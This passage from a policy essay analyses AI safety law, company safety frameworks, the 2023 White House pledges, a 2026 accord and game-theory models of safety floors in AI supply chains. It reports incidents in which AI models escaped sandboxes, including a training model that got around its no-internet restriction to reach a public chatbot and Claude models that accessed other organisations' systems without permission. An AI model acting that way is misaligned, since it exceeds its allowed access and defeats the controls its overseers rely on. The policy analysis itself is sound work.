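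SB 53 sets no standard for how closely a model must follow instructions. The EU's rules come closer to one, because a company that signed the Code must explain to the AI Office, before selling a powerful model in Europe, why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk of losing control over the model. A model that exceeds its authority would have made that explanation harder to write, and the EU had gained the power to impose fines eight weeks earlier. This might have influenced OpenAI, but the company's legal framework describes most of its thresholds for loss of control as exploratory, so the model had not exceeded a fixed legal limit.

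Several recent incidents with OpenAI's experimental models are stronger candidates for the cause. After one involving Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks in summer 2026 and held back some larger training runs until it had set stricter security conditions. On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to have no internet access got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training and some other work with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

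OpenAI disclosed the September incident five days after it happened. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report incidents in which a model deceptively subverts their controls, so the law may have encouraged OpenAI to disclose promptly if it thought this incident qualified. The law does not require developers to suspend training after such an incident.

OpenAI's voluntary framework probably played a larger part in another pause. In August, the company said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development at that level. SB 53 does not specify those safeguards, but its general duty to follow a published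 framework may have made it riskier for OpenAI to ignore such a result.

Anthropic's delay in November was different because it came before the model existed. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay ran from November to January, at least six weeks, to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as intended. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had acted "proactively".

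No American or European rule sets a standard that a developer must meet before it starts pretraining. Anthropic's revised policy did not clearly require the delay either. The company had withdrawn its general promise to pause, and since April the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it chooses. The delay therefore went beyond the law and probably beyond the company's written commitments, which shows that weaker written promises do not always lead to weaker conduct.

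Law did play a part in how the public learned about the delay, but the best evidence of this precaution came from securities law, which has nothing to do with AI safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. The filing listed the delay as a risk to investors because slower progress could reduce revenue. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so the post accepts that some delay took place. But outsiders never saw the original November date and cannot check when training starts.

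Expected legislation is another possible motive. Amodei's announcement also called for AI legislation, and the same blog reports a proposal that Congress should make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait. A company that wants a rule can strengthen its case by showing that it can live with a milder version, and it would benefit if competitors then had to wait too. If that was part of Anthropic's motive, the prospect of a law has already led to a precaution. The evidence fits equally well with Anthropic thinking the wait is right whether or not Congress acts.

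Critics can add that both decisions made commercial sense without a law. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day. OpenAI sells agents to businesses, which would be angry if a model acted without permission.

### Did the law preserve the practice or rename it?

A law that copies existing practice may still stop firms from dropping that practice later. Anthropic made this argument for SB 53 in its December 2025 post on compliance, saying the law keeps commitments from being "abandoned quietly". If that is right, comparing safety frameworks from 2025 and 2026 would show no change even though the law had worked.

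Some of what happened fits this argument. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The same four companies weakened their promises to pause. SB 53 did not require them to keep either commitment, but it did require them to publish frameworks, and all four kept publishing theirs and made them fuller. We would expect this pattern if legal duties keep a practice in place while competition leads companies to weaken or drop promises that the law does not require them to keep.

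Cost explains the contrast just as well. Publishing a document costs a large developer very little, whereas pausing development or refusing military contracts can cost it a lot of revenue. Companies might have kept the cheap commitment and dropped the expensive ones without any law. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to check whether companies kept a cheap commitment that no law required.

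The argument that the law only relabelled existing practice and added a small fine rests on the developers' documents. OpenAI carried its thresholds for biological and chemical risk into the legal framework almost unchanged. Anthropic wrote that much of its compliance framework reflected practices it had followed for years. The elements that METR counted in December 2025 match much of what the law requires developers to describe.

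The law has changed some procedures. OpenAI now has to assess its legal framework at least once a year, publish material changes with reasons within 30 days, and report to the board of its Irish subsidiary on European risks. A company can still weaken a commitment, but it has to do so publicly. Meta's new provisions on loss of control and OpenAI's category for manipulation also correspond to risks named in the rules. These direct effects are modest, and the manipulation category may also be a spillover from Europe to America.

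There is less evidence that the law weakened voluntary commitments. The companies that weakened their promises were under competitive pressure that would have existed without the law, and Anthropic's explanation concerns its rivals. The law may have made the change easier, since a company can point to its compliance framework as proof that it still accepts binding rules. Magic and G42 would be a useful comparison because they had conditions for halting development in December 2025 and are probably not covered by SB 53. If they keep those conditions while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta retreat from theirs, the law becomes a more plausible cause. If they drop them too, competition is the better explanation, though both companies are further from the frontier and face less pressure to keep up.

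New York's stricter rules on what frameworks must contain will offer another test from January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI could meet them by moving detailed commitments from their voluntary policies into their legal ones, where a regulator could enforce them. They could also write new detail only for the legal document and let the voluntary policy shrink.

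## White House pledges made in place of a law

Safety pledges can also come before a law or take its place. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first safety framework, the White House persuaded seven AI companies to sign a list of voluntary commitments. In September 2026, it obtained a second pledge from six companies. Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models by either date.

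### The 2023 commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The three-page document contained eight commitments. Companies promised to:

- test their models by attacking them, known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect model weights from theft
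- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- study risks to society
- build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change

The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force. On a literal reading, parts of the pledge may already have expired, because California's frontier law now covers risk reports and the protection of model weights.

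The July pledges covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model, so the pledges also applied to new models from companies behind the frontier.

The pledges did not prevent binding rules. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that placed requirements on AI developers. President Trump later revoked the order, but nobody withdrew the pledges.

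### Which promises the companies kept

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and scored every company 1 or 0 on each. A company earned a 1 only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team then settled the rest.

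| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
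| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The average was 53%. The study lists Adobe at 36.7%, but its averages add up only if Adobe scored 50%, so the table uses 50%.

Scores also varied widely between promises. These are the averages for four of the eight commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
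| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The top score overstates how well the companies did. Half of them made no audio or image models, and most of those received full scores despite having no such content to mark. The other half averaged about 84%. The information-sharing score is also inflated, because every company earned a point for belonging to a government-run consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the government test their models directly.

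Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to report publicly, so some of the eleven may have had good protection they didn't disclose, as with the missing hiring audits in New York. Not disclosing security measures can also be sensible. A year later, METR found that the safety frameworks of Cohere, Meta and Nvidia, which had all scored zero, included weight protection. These companies may have improved their security in 2025, or they may only have described existing measures because they had promised in Seoul to publish a framework.

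Companies mostly kept the promises that were inexpensive to keep or good for business. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they would do anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every risk named in the pledge, only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

Some promises were too vague to score with confidence. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

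Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' behaviour before July 2023, so their results don't show what the pledge changed. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. The researchers suspect the first group's business practices already matched the promises better. They recommend that companies report what they have done for each promise, perhaps six months after a pledge, partly to show whether they acted differently because of the pledge.

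### The 2026 accord

In summer 2026, several AI models got out of their test environments. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The one-page text sets out four layers of controls and audits.

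| Layer in the accord | What existed before it |
|---|---|
| Internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and on models that break into other systems | All six companies had published safety frameworks, and California required large developers to follow theirs |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Five of the six had promised in 2023 to empower their trust and safety teams, but by the end of 2024 only Google had public evidence of it |
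| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators earlier that month, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 |
| An independent board committee that oversees the other three | Weak internal checks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers |

The first layer mostly restates existing practice. The third layer could change more, especially at Meta, whose framework had no mechanism for outside audits. But a company that expects to need an auditor in 2028 to meet Illinois requirements may have agreed to hire one a year early, so not all of this change would be due to the pledge.

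The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies, according to National Law Review. It has no rules on who counts as an independent auditor, how the auditor should test, or whether anyone must publish the results.

Unlike the 2023 pledge, the accord does not end once a law is in place. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as stating that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The companies also committed to the measures whether or not a law requires them.

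The original text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). By 31 December each company will form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If each company writes its own standards, an auditor can confirm that the company met them even if they are low.

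### What the signatories had asked for

Some of the same companies had called for stricter measures that month. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a three-part plan. In the first part, every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety measures, report incidents and test models during training. Anthropic promised to give this access and offered the evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept such evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, voiced support, as Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*.

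In the second part, companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and the government would waive antitrust law if necessary. The third part was coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones.

Seventeen days later, the accord contained weaker versions of the first two parts. It requires an outside auditor or evaluator, but not one with permanent access. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, but they set no limit on the speed of progress. The accord does not provide for coordination with other governments.

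OpenAI had also asked for binding rules. In June it proposed a federal framework that would turn recent and pending state laws into national law, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Less than four months later, it signed a document with no legal force.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which had refused to sign Europe's Code of Practice, was the main author of the accord. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the signing. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 pledge, did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text.

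### How the threat of a law produces a pledge

Political substitution can be deliberate, since a company may take a cheap precaution now to make a more expensive rule less likely later. Similarly, companies joined the 33/50 pollution programme hoping for fewer inspections.

A hypothetical industry does 20,000 hours of safety testing a year. A proposed law would raise this to 100,000 hours, at $100 for each additional hour, or $8 million in total. The industry thinks the law has a 40% chance of passing. It can pledge to do 40,000 hours, which would cost $2 million more than it spends now and cut the chance of the law to 15%. If the law passes anyway, it replaces the pledge.

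Without the pledge, the industry faces a 40% chance of a law that would cost it $8 million, for an expected cost of $3.2 million. With the pledge, it has an 85% chance of paying $2 million and a 15% chance of paying $8 million, for an expected cost of $2.9 million, so it has a reason to pledge. The pledge's effect on testing depends on how much testing the law would produce.

| Expected testing hours per year | No pledge | Pledge |
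|---|---|---|
| All the hours the law adds are testing | 52,000 | 49,000 |
| Half the hours the law adds are paperwork | 36,000 | 43,000 |

In the first row, the pledge lowers safety even though the industry doubles its testing. Whenever an hour of testing costs the same under the pledge and the law, a pledge that saves the industry money in expectation must also reduce the expected amount of testing. The industry and the public can both gain only if the pledge provides safety at a lower cost than the law, as in the second row, or if it starts years earlier.

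A general rule follows. Let *p* be the chance of the law without the pledge and *q* the chance with it. Let *s* be the additional safety work that the pledge brings and *S* the additional work that the law would bring. The pledge raises expected safety if

*s* ÷ *S* > (*p* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.25 ÷ 0.85, or about 29%, so a pledge does harm on balance if it provides less than that share of what the law would add. A pledge that only repeats current practice adds nothing, so it does harm if it lowers the chance of the law at all. But if the law had no chance of passing, *p* and *q* are both zero, and any work the pledge adds is a gain.

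Pledges also tend to weaken with time. Once the threat of a law has passed, companies have less reason to keep the promises that helped remove it. Companies that never signed, such as Microsoft and Amazon in 2026, also benefit from the reduced threat.

### Did the accord replace a law?

The evidence that the accord lowered the chance of regulation is suggestive. In early September, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) described how proposals for binding reviews of AI had repeatedly been made voluntary, and cited reports that Zuckerberg had phoned Trump about a proposed regulator. At the signing, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting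 responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts this with the view of Amodei, who signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

However, this administration was unlikely to regulate AI anyway, so the pledge may have had little regulation to prevent. The accord also did not stop the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, from acting. A day after the signing, news emerged that the agency would investigate AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over risks to consumers. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls this the first major US regulatory action since the incidents.

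The accord could matter more for state laws and for a future Congress. Legislators could cite companies' voluntary use of auditors as a reason to repeal the audit rule in Illinois, or as evidence that a federal audit rule would cost companies little. The clause on codifying the measures helps the case for a federal rule.

### Who could punish a broken pledge?

Supporters argue that the accord is more than a promise. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the FTC could punish a company that breaks a public commitment. In its view, the accord combines flexibility with a way to deal with bad actors, and it avoids government licensing of auditors. Flexibility is also the main reason to expect a pledge to achieve safety at lower cost than a law, since detailed technical rules can go out of date quickly.

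The FTC's record gives this some support. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, a law firm's note, describes an agency that has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about them. The FTC could easily pursue a company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor. A breach of the duty to have "robust" controls would be much harder to prove, and Cato itself asks who would decide what the word means.

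Cato also worries about a government that can punish companies without clear limits, citing Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and export controls on that company's models. It adds that a new developer that never signed the accord would not have broken any promise, although courts might come to treat the accord as the industry's standard of care. That would turn a voluntary pledge into a duty for companies such as Microsoft, but it could take years of litigation.

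Critics doubt that companies should write the rules. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) responded to Amodei's essay less than two weeks before the accord. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and concludes that regulation should therefore set the incentives. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. If legislators believe that appearance, the pledge protects the company from oversight with almost no effort on its part.

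*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models developers who race to dominate a field and can either work safely or take risks to go faster. In the model, punishing all risk-taking can leave society worse off, because it also slows useful innovation where the danger is small. Letting developers choose whether to join a safety agreement, with sanctions only for those who join and break it, produces good outcomes in all the short races considered, whether other developers or an institution impose the punishment.

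A hypothetical example shows why penalties for breaking a pledge matter. If two developers both work safely, each earns $50 million. If only one takes risks, it earns $70 million and the other earns $10 million. If both take risks, accidents reduce their earnings to $30 million each. Each developer therefore earns more by taking risks, whatever the other does, and a pledge without penalties doesn't change that. With a $25 million penalty for breaking the pledge, a developer that took risks would earn $45 million if the other worked safely and $5 million if both took risks. Working safely would then earn more in both cases, and both developers would gain by signing.

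The 2023 pledge had no such penalty, and neither does the accord. The FTC could impose one, but only for breaches it can detect. The accord does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings, so an auditor could report a serious failure to the board committee without the FTC, the other signatories or the public learning of it.

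## Rules on downstream firms and the effort of model makers

The White House accord binds, at most, the companies that signed it. A law can also cover only part of an industry, such as the firms that build products on other companies' AI models. The companies that make the models may then do less safety work because they know the downstream firms are required to do it.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer of Cornell Tech gives the example of a company that builds software for summarising doctors' notes. The company starts with a general-purpose model that a large developer has already trained and tested, then adapts it to medicine, checks it on clinical cases, arranges human review and watches for errors. The developer cannot foresee every clinical use, and the medical company cannot easily find weaknesses that came with the model.

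If a law sets a minimum level of safety for the medical software but not for the model, two theoretical analyses predict different results. In one, the developer cuts its safety work so much that the finished product can be less safe than it would be without the law. In the other, the developer does at least as much safety work as it would without the law.

### A game between two firms

The pessimistic result comes from Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Their game has two players, a model maker and a specialist, such as the medical company. The maker moves first and brings the technology to a safety level *m*. The specialist then raises it to a final level *s*. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is *r* × *s*. The firms split it in a proportion they agreed beforehand, and the maker's share is *d*. Each step up in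 safety costs more than the one before, so costs grow with the square of the effort:

Maker's profit = *d* × *r* × *s* − *a* × *m*²

Specialist's profit = (1 − *d*) × *r* × *s* − *b* × (*s* − *m*)²

Here *a* and *b* determine how much safety work costs each firm. A regulator can set a minimum for *m*, which the maker must meet, or a minimum for *s*, which the specialist must meet. The specialist's minimum applies to the finished product, so the maker's safety work counts towards it. If either firm would lose money, it drops out and neither firm earns anything.

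Suppose *r*, *a* and *b* all equal 1 and the firms share revenue equally. The specialist decides last and takes the maker's level as given. Without a rule, each unit of safety it adds earns it 0.5 at a marginal cost of 2 × (*s* − *m*), so it adds 0.25 whatever the maker did. The maker can foresee this, so it knows that each unit it contributes makes the final product one unit safer. That unit earns the maker 0.5 at a marginal cost of 2 × *m*, so it also contributes 0.25. The product's safety reaches 0.50, and each firm earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

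### A floor that lowers safety

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, which it already does. The maker then knows that the product will reach 0.49 even if the maker does nothing. For any contribution up to 0.24, the product ends at 0.49 and the maker's revenue is 0.245, so its own safety work only adds to its costs. It therefore invests nothing and earns 0.245, more than 0.1875.

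The specialist has to supply the whole 0.49 itself. Its profit falls to 0.5 × 0.49 − 0.49² = 0.0049, but it still complies, because dropping out would earn it nothing. The finished product is slightly less safe than it was without the law.

The law raises the specialist's effort from 0.25 to 0.49, a direct effect of 0.24, and its spillover lowers the maker's effort by 0.25. An inspector would find full compliance, and a researcher who studied only the regulated firm would see its effort nearly double and conclude that the law had worked.

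Lower floors can do more damage. A maker that does nothing earns half the floor, which is more than 0.1875 if the floor is above 0.375. Floors below 0.375 change nothing. Floors between 0.375 and 0.50 make the product less safe. A floor of 0.38 cuts its safety from 0.50 to 0.38, and the loss shrinks as the floor rises towards 0.50. Floors above 0.50 improve safety because the product has to meet them.

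### Products that the law does not cover

A model maker usually sells to many firms, so a rule for one product can affect others. The game's equations allow for several specialists. Suppose the same maker serves two, with the same costs and revenue shares as before. Without a law, each unit of the maker's safety work raises its revenue from both products, so it contributes 0.50 and both products reach 0.75. Then a law sets a floor of 0.74 for the first specialist's product only.

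| | No law | Floor of 0.74 on the first product |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's contribution | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Safety of the regulated product | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Safety of the unregulated product | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The regulated product hardly changes, but the unregulated one loses a third of its safety, even though its specialist works just as hard as before. A strict floor also makes the unregulated product less safe. If the floor is 1, the regulated product's safety rises from 0.75 to 1, while the unregulated product's falls to about 0.54. In practice, the size of this spillover would depend on how much of the maker's safety work serves both products. Testing for errors in medical terms does little for a travel chatbot, but training the model to admit uncertainty helps both products.

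### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove that the numerical result above holds more generally. If costs are quadratic and both firms receive some of the revenue, there is always a floor on the specialist, set below the level the market would reach without it, that makes the product less safe.

The paper also analyses a game with a second quality, performance, which brings in revenue too. Each firm's cost of adding performance *x* and safety *y* is *c* × *x*² + 2*k* × *x* × *y* + *e* × *y*². The number *k* measures how the two interact. If it is positive, work on one makes the other more expensive, and if it is negative, work on one makes the other cheaper. With revenue of *v* per unit of performance and *w* per unit of safety, Laufer and colleagues prove in a later version of the paper that a harmful floor exists if, for both firms,

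*k* < the smallest of √(*c* × *e*), *c* × *w* ÷ *v* and *e* × *v* ÷ *w*

If all the other numbers are 1, this means *k* < 1. The condition ensures that firms would invest in both performance and safety even without a rule. It holds when the two are independent, help each other, or conflict only moderately. If the market would produce no safety, a floor could not make the product less safe.

The theorem shows that harmful floors exist but not how much harm they do, which depends partly on the revenue split. In the game with safety alone, only floors between 0.475 and 0.50 are harmful if the maker's fixed share is 10%, but the range widens to about 0.29 to 0.50 if its share is 90%. This is because the maker gains more from leaving the work to the specialist when it keeps more of the revenue.

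Firms might renegotiate the revenue split once they know about the law, but safety would still fall. Laufer and colleagues apply the floor of 0.49 to firms that choose the split with the highest joint profit. The maker then gets 87.75% of the revenue. It has to invest 0.245 to keep the specialist from dropping out, and the specialist adds another 0.245, so the product's safety again ends at 0.49. The maker's effort falls by only 2%, and the specialist's does not rise. The big shift in effort between the firms therefore depends on the split being fixed.

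PNAS published the work in July 2026. The headline of Yildirim's (2026) news report, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, overstates the result. Many weak floors change nothing, and a floor on the model maker alone never backfires in the game. Laufer writes that the model does not measure any existing law.

Still, many actual laws fit Laufer's definition of a weak rule, which is a floor at or below what firms would reach anyway. Legislatures tend to require what the leading firms already do. The American frontier laws that follow this pattern bind model makers, and the game predicts no harm from weak rules on them. A similar law for hiring tools or medical software would be riskier because it would bind downstream firms.

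### Floors for both firms

A rule can also help everyone in the game. The table uses the same numbers as before, with one specialist and an equal split.

| Floors | Maker adds | Specialist adds | Product's safety | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the maker | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
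| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the maker and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With floors for both, the product is twice as safe as without a law and both firms earn a third more. A floor of 1 for the specialist alone makes the product equally safe, but the maker takes all the profit. If a small rise in costs then drove the specialist out of business, there would be no product.

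Without a law, the firms could earn 0.25 each if both contributed 0.50. They don't, because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the revenue that work brings in. Promises don't solve this. If the maker contributed 0.50 first, the specialist could break its promise, add only 0.25 and earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The maker would then earn 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement. The maker expects this and contributes only 0.25.

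Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device because it makes the promise binding. They prove that both firms' profits rise when the floors are set slightly above what each firm would do anyway, with the product's floor raised by twice as much as the maker's. The proof for the version with performance also requires that *k* is not strongly negative. They suggest that the higher profits may explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

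In the game, the firms can agree only on how to split revenue. If their contract could also specify how much testing each must do, and each could check the other's work, they would not need joint floors set by law. The argument for such floors is therefore strongest where a specialist cannot tell how carefully the maker tested its model.

A very low floor for the maker is not enough. If the maker's floor is 0.1 and the specialist's is 0.49, the maker does the minimum and earns 0.235, and the product still only reaches the specialist's floor of 0.49. The maker's floor has to be about 0.24 or higher to prevent this.

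### Fees negotiated after the maker has invested

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy of Sofia University, analyses a market in which several downstream firms use the same maker's model and compete for customers. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with AI chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. Both the maker and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by collecting more safety training data. The maker's data help every agency, but an agency's own data suit its task better.

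The maker first chooses how much safety data to collect. The agencies then each negotiate a fee for using the model, decide how much data of their own to add, and finally compete for customers. Each agency has a target level of safety, beyond which more data would cost more than the accidents it prevents, and it adds only enough data to reach that target.

In an example with invented numbers, eight agencies subscribe to the model and each has a target of 5. A unit of data costs 1, whoever collects it. If the maker has *n* units, they are worth √*n* units to each agency, so each agency needs to collect √*n* fewer of its own. Through negotiation, the maker gets half of the eight agencies' total saving, or 4 × √*n*. The model starts with 1 unit before any additional safety training, so the maker pays *n* − 1. Its gain, 4 × √*n* − (*n* − 1), is highest at *n* = 4.

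| Rule | Maker's data | Worth to each agency | Each agency adds | Safety of each product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Floor of 4 for products | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Floor of 6 for products | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Floor of 16 for the maker's data | 16 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A floor of 4 for products is weak in Laufer's sense, but it does no harm. If the maker collected less data, each agency would have to collect more and would pay a lower fee, so the maker would lose money. Under the floor of 6, each unit of the maker's data still saves the agencies as much as before, so the maker collects the same amount. If a market has enough downstream firms, the maker's data alone can take every product past the target. A floor above the level that data reaches can then make the maker collect more.

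The last row shows substitution in the opposite direction. When a rule makes the maker collect four times as much data, the agencies cut their own collection from 3 units to 1, and the products are no safer. A researcher who watched only the maker would again be misled. The rule does reduce the industry's spending on additional data from 27 to 23, because the maker's data serve all eight agencies. But the maker's gain falls from 5 to 1, so it would not collect this much data voluntarily.

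In the game by Laufer and colleagues, a floor of 0.5 for the maker raised the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.75, because the specialist kept adding 0.25. The specialist did so because each unit of safety brings in the same revenue, however safe the product already is. In Tsoy's game, each unit prevents fewer accidents than the last, so a firm with a safer model has less reason to make it safer still.

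### Which assumption matters

Tsoy says the results on floors for downstream firms differ because the other game uses simple quadratic costs and does not directly model competition and bargaining. One of these differences, how the maker gets paid, is enough to reverse the result.

For example, suppose costs are still quadratic and there is still one specialist, but a fee replaces the fixed revenue share. The firms negotiate the fee after the maker has done its safety work, and it splits the gain from the product equally. The specialist keeps all revenue beyond the fee, so without a law it adds 0.50. The maker contributes 0.25, and the product reaches 0.75. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product to at least 0.74. If the maker did nothing, the specialist would have to supply all 0.74, and the gain from the product would fall from 0.50 to about 0.19. The maker's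 half would fall from 0.25 to about 0.10, while it would save only 0.0625 in costs, so it keeps contributing 0.25. Under a floor of 0.90, it contributes 0.30.

A model maker that leaves more safety work to its customers earns less if the price reflects how much work remains, but not if the price is fixed before the model is built. Many small firms pay a published price per unit of text, which fits neither case exactly. The maker sets that price after building the model but does not adjust it to the amount of safety work an individual customer, such as a medical company, has to do.

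Competition between model makers could also matter, because a specialist that has to do more safety work might switch to a safer model. Laufer and colleagues leave this question open. Tsoy argues that adding rival makers would lower fees without changing investment, as long as switching is hard enough that makers earn a profit.

### Liability, reputation and catastrophe

Laufer and colleagues do not model liability. In Tsoy's main model, only downstream firms bear the cost of accidents, but in an appendix the maker is liable too. If the regulator only shifts part of the existing liability from the firms to the maker, investment does not change, because the maker recovers the cost through higher fees. Adding new liability can increase investment if safety work can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the added cost mainly makes the product less profitable, and investment can fall.

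Neither game includes damage to the maker's own reputation, and such damage would not necessarily prevent free-riding. If customers judge the maker by the finished product, the specialist's compliance also protects the maker's reputation. The maker has a stronger reason to keep working on safety if customers can see that its model caused an accident, or if the law also binds the maker. The law does bind the leading developers, and they have kept publishing safety frameworks.

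The largest omission is catastrophic risk, which Tsoy explicitly excludes. Laufer and colleagues reduce safety to a single number that customers pay for. But a model that helps someone build a weapon can do harm without passing through any specialist's product, and a medical software company cannot prevent that harm. A rule for downstream firms would therefore be a poor substitute for the maker's precautions, even if it did not weaken them.

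UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn that does include catastrophe. It models rival developers racing to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, rather than a maker and its customers. The more rivals there are, the larger the share of its resources each developer spends on speed rather than safety. If one can credibly commit to slowing down, the others should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. This supports the idea of regulation as a commitment device, though here it would bind competitors to each other. The accord's signatories have only a promise.

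Both supply-chain models also assume that firms obey the rules. Weak enforcement could make free-riding worse. In the first game, suppose specialists ignore the floor of 0.49 half the time. The maker then does best by halving its contribution to 0.125. Specialists that comply still deliver 0.49, but the others deliver only 0.375. The average is about 0.43, compared with 0.49 under full compliance and 0.50 with no law.

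### What data would decide between the models

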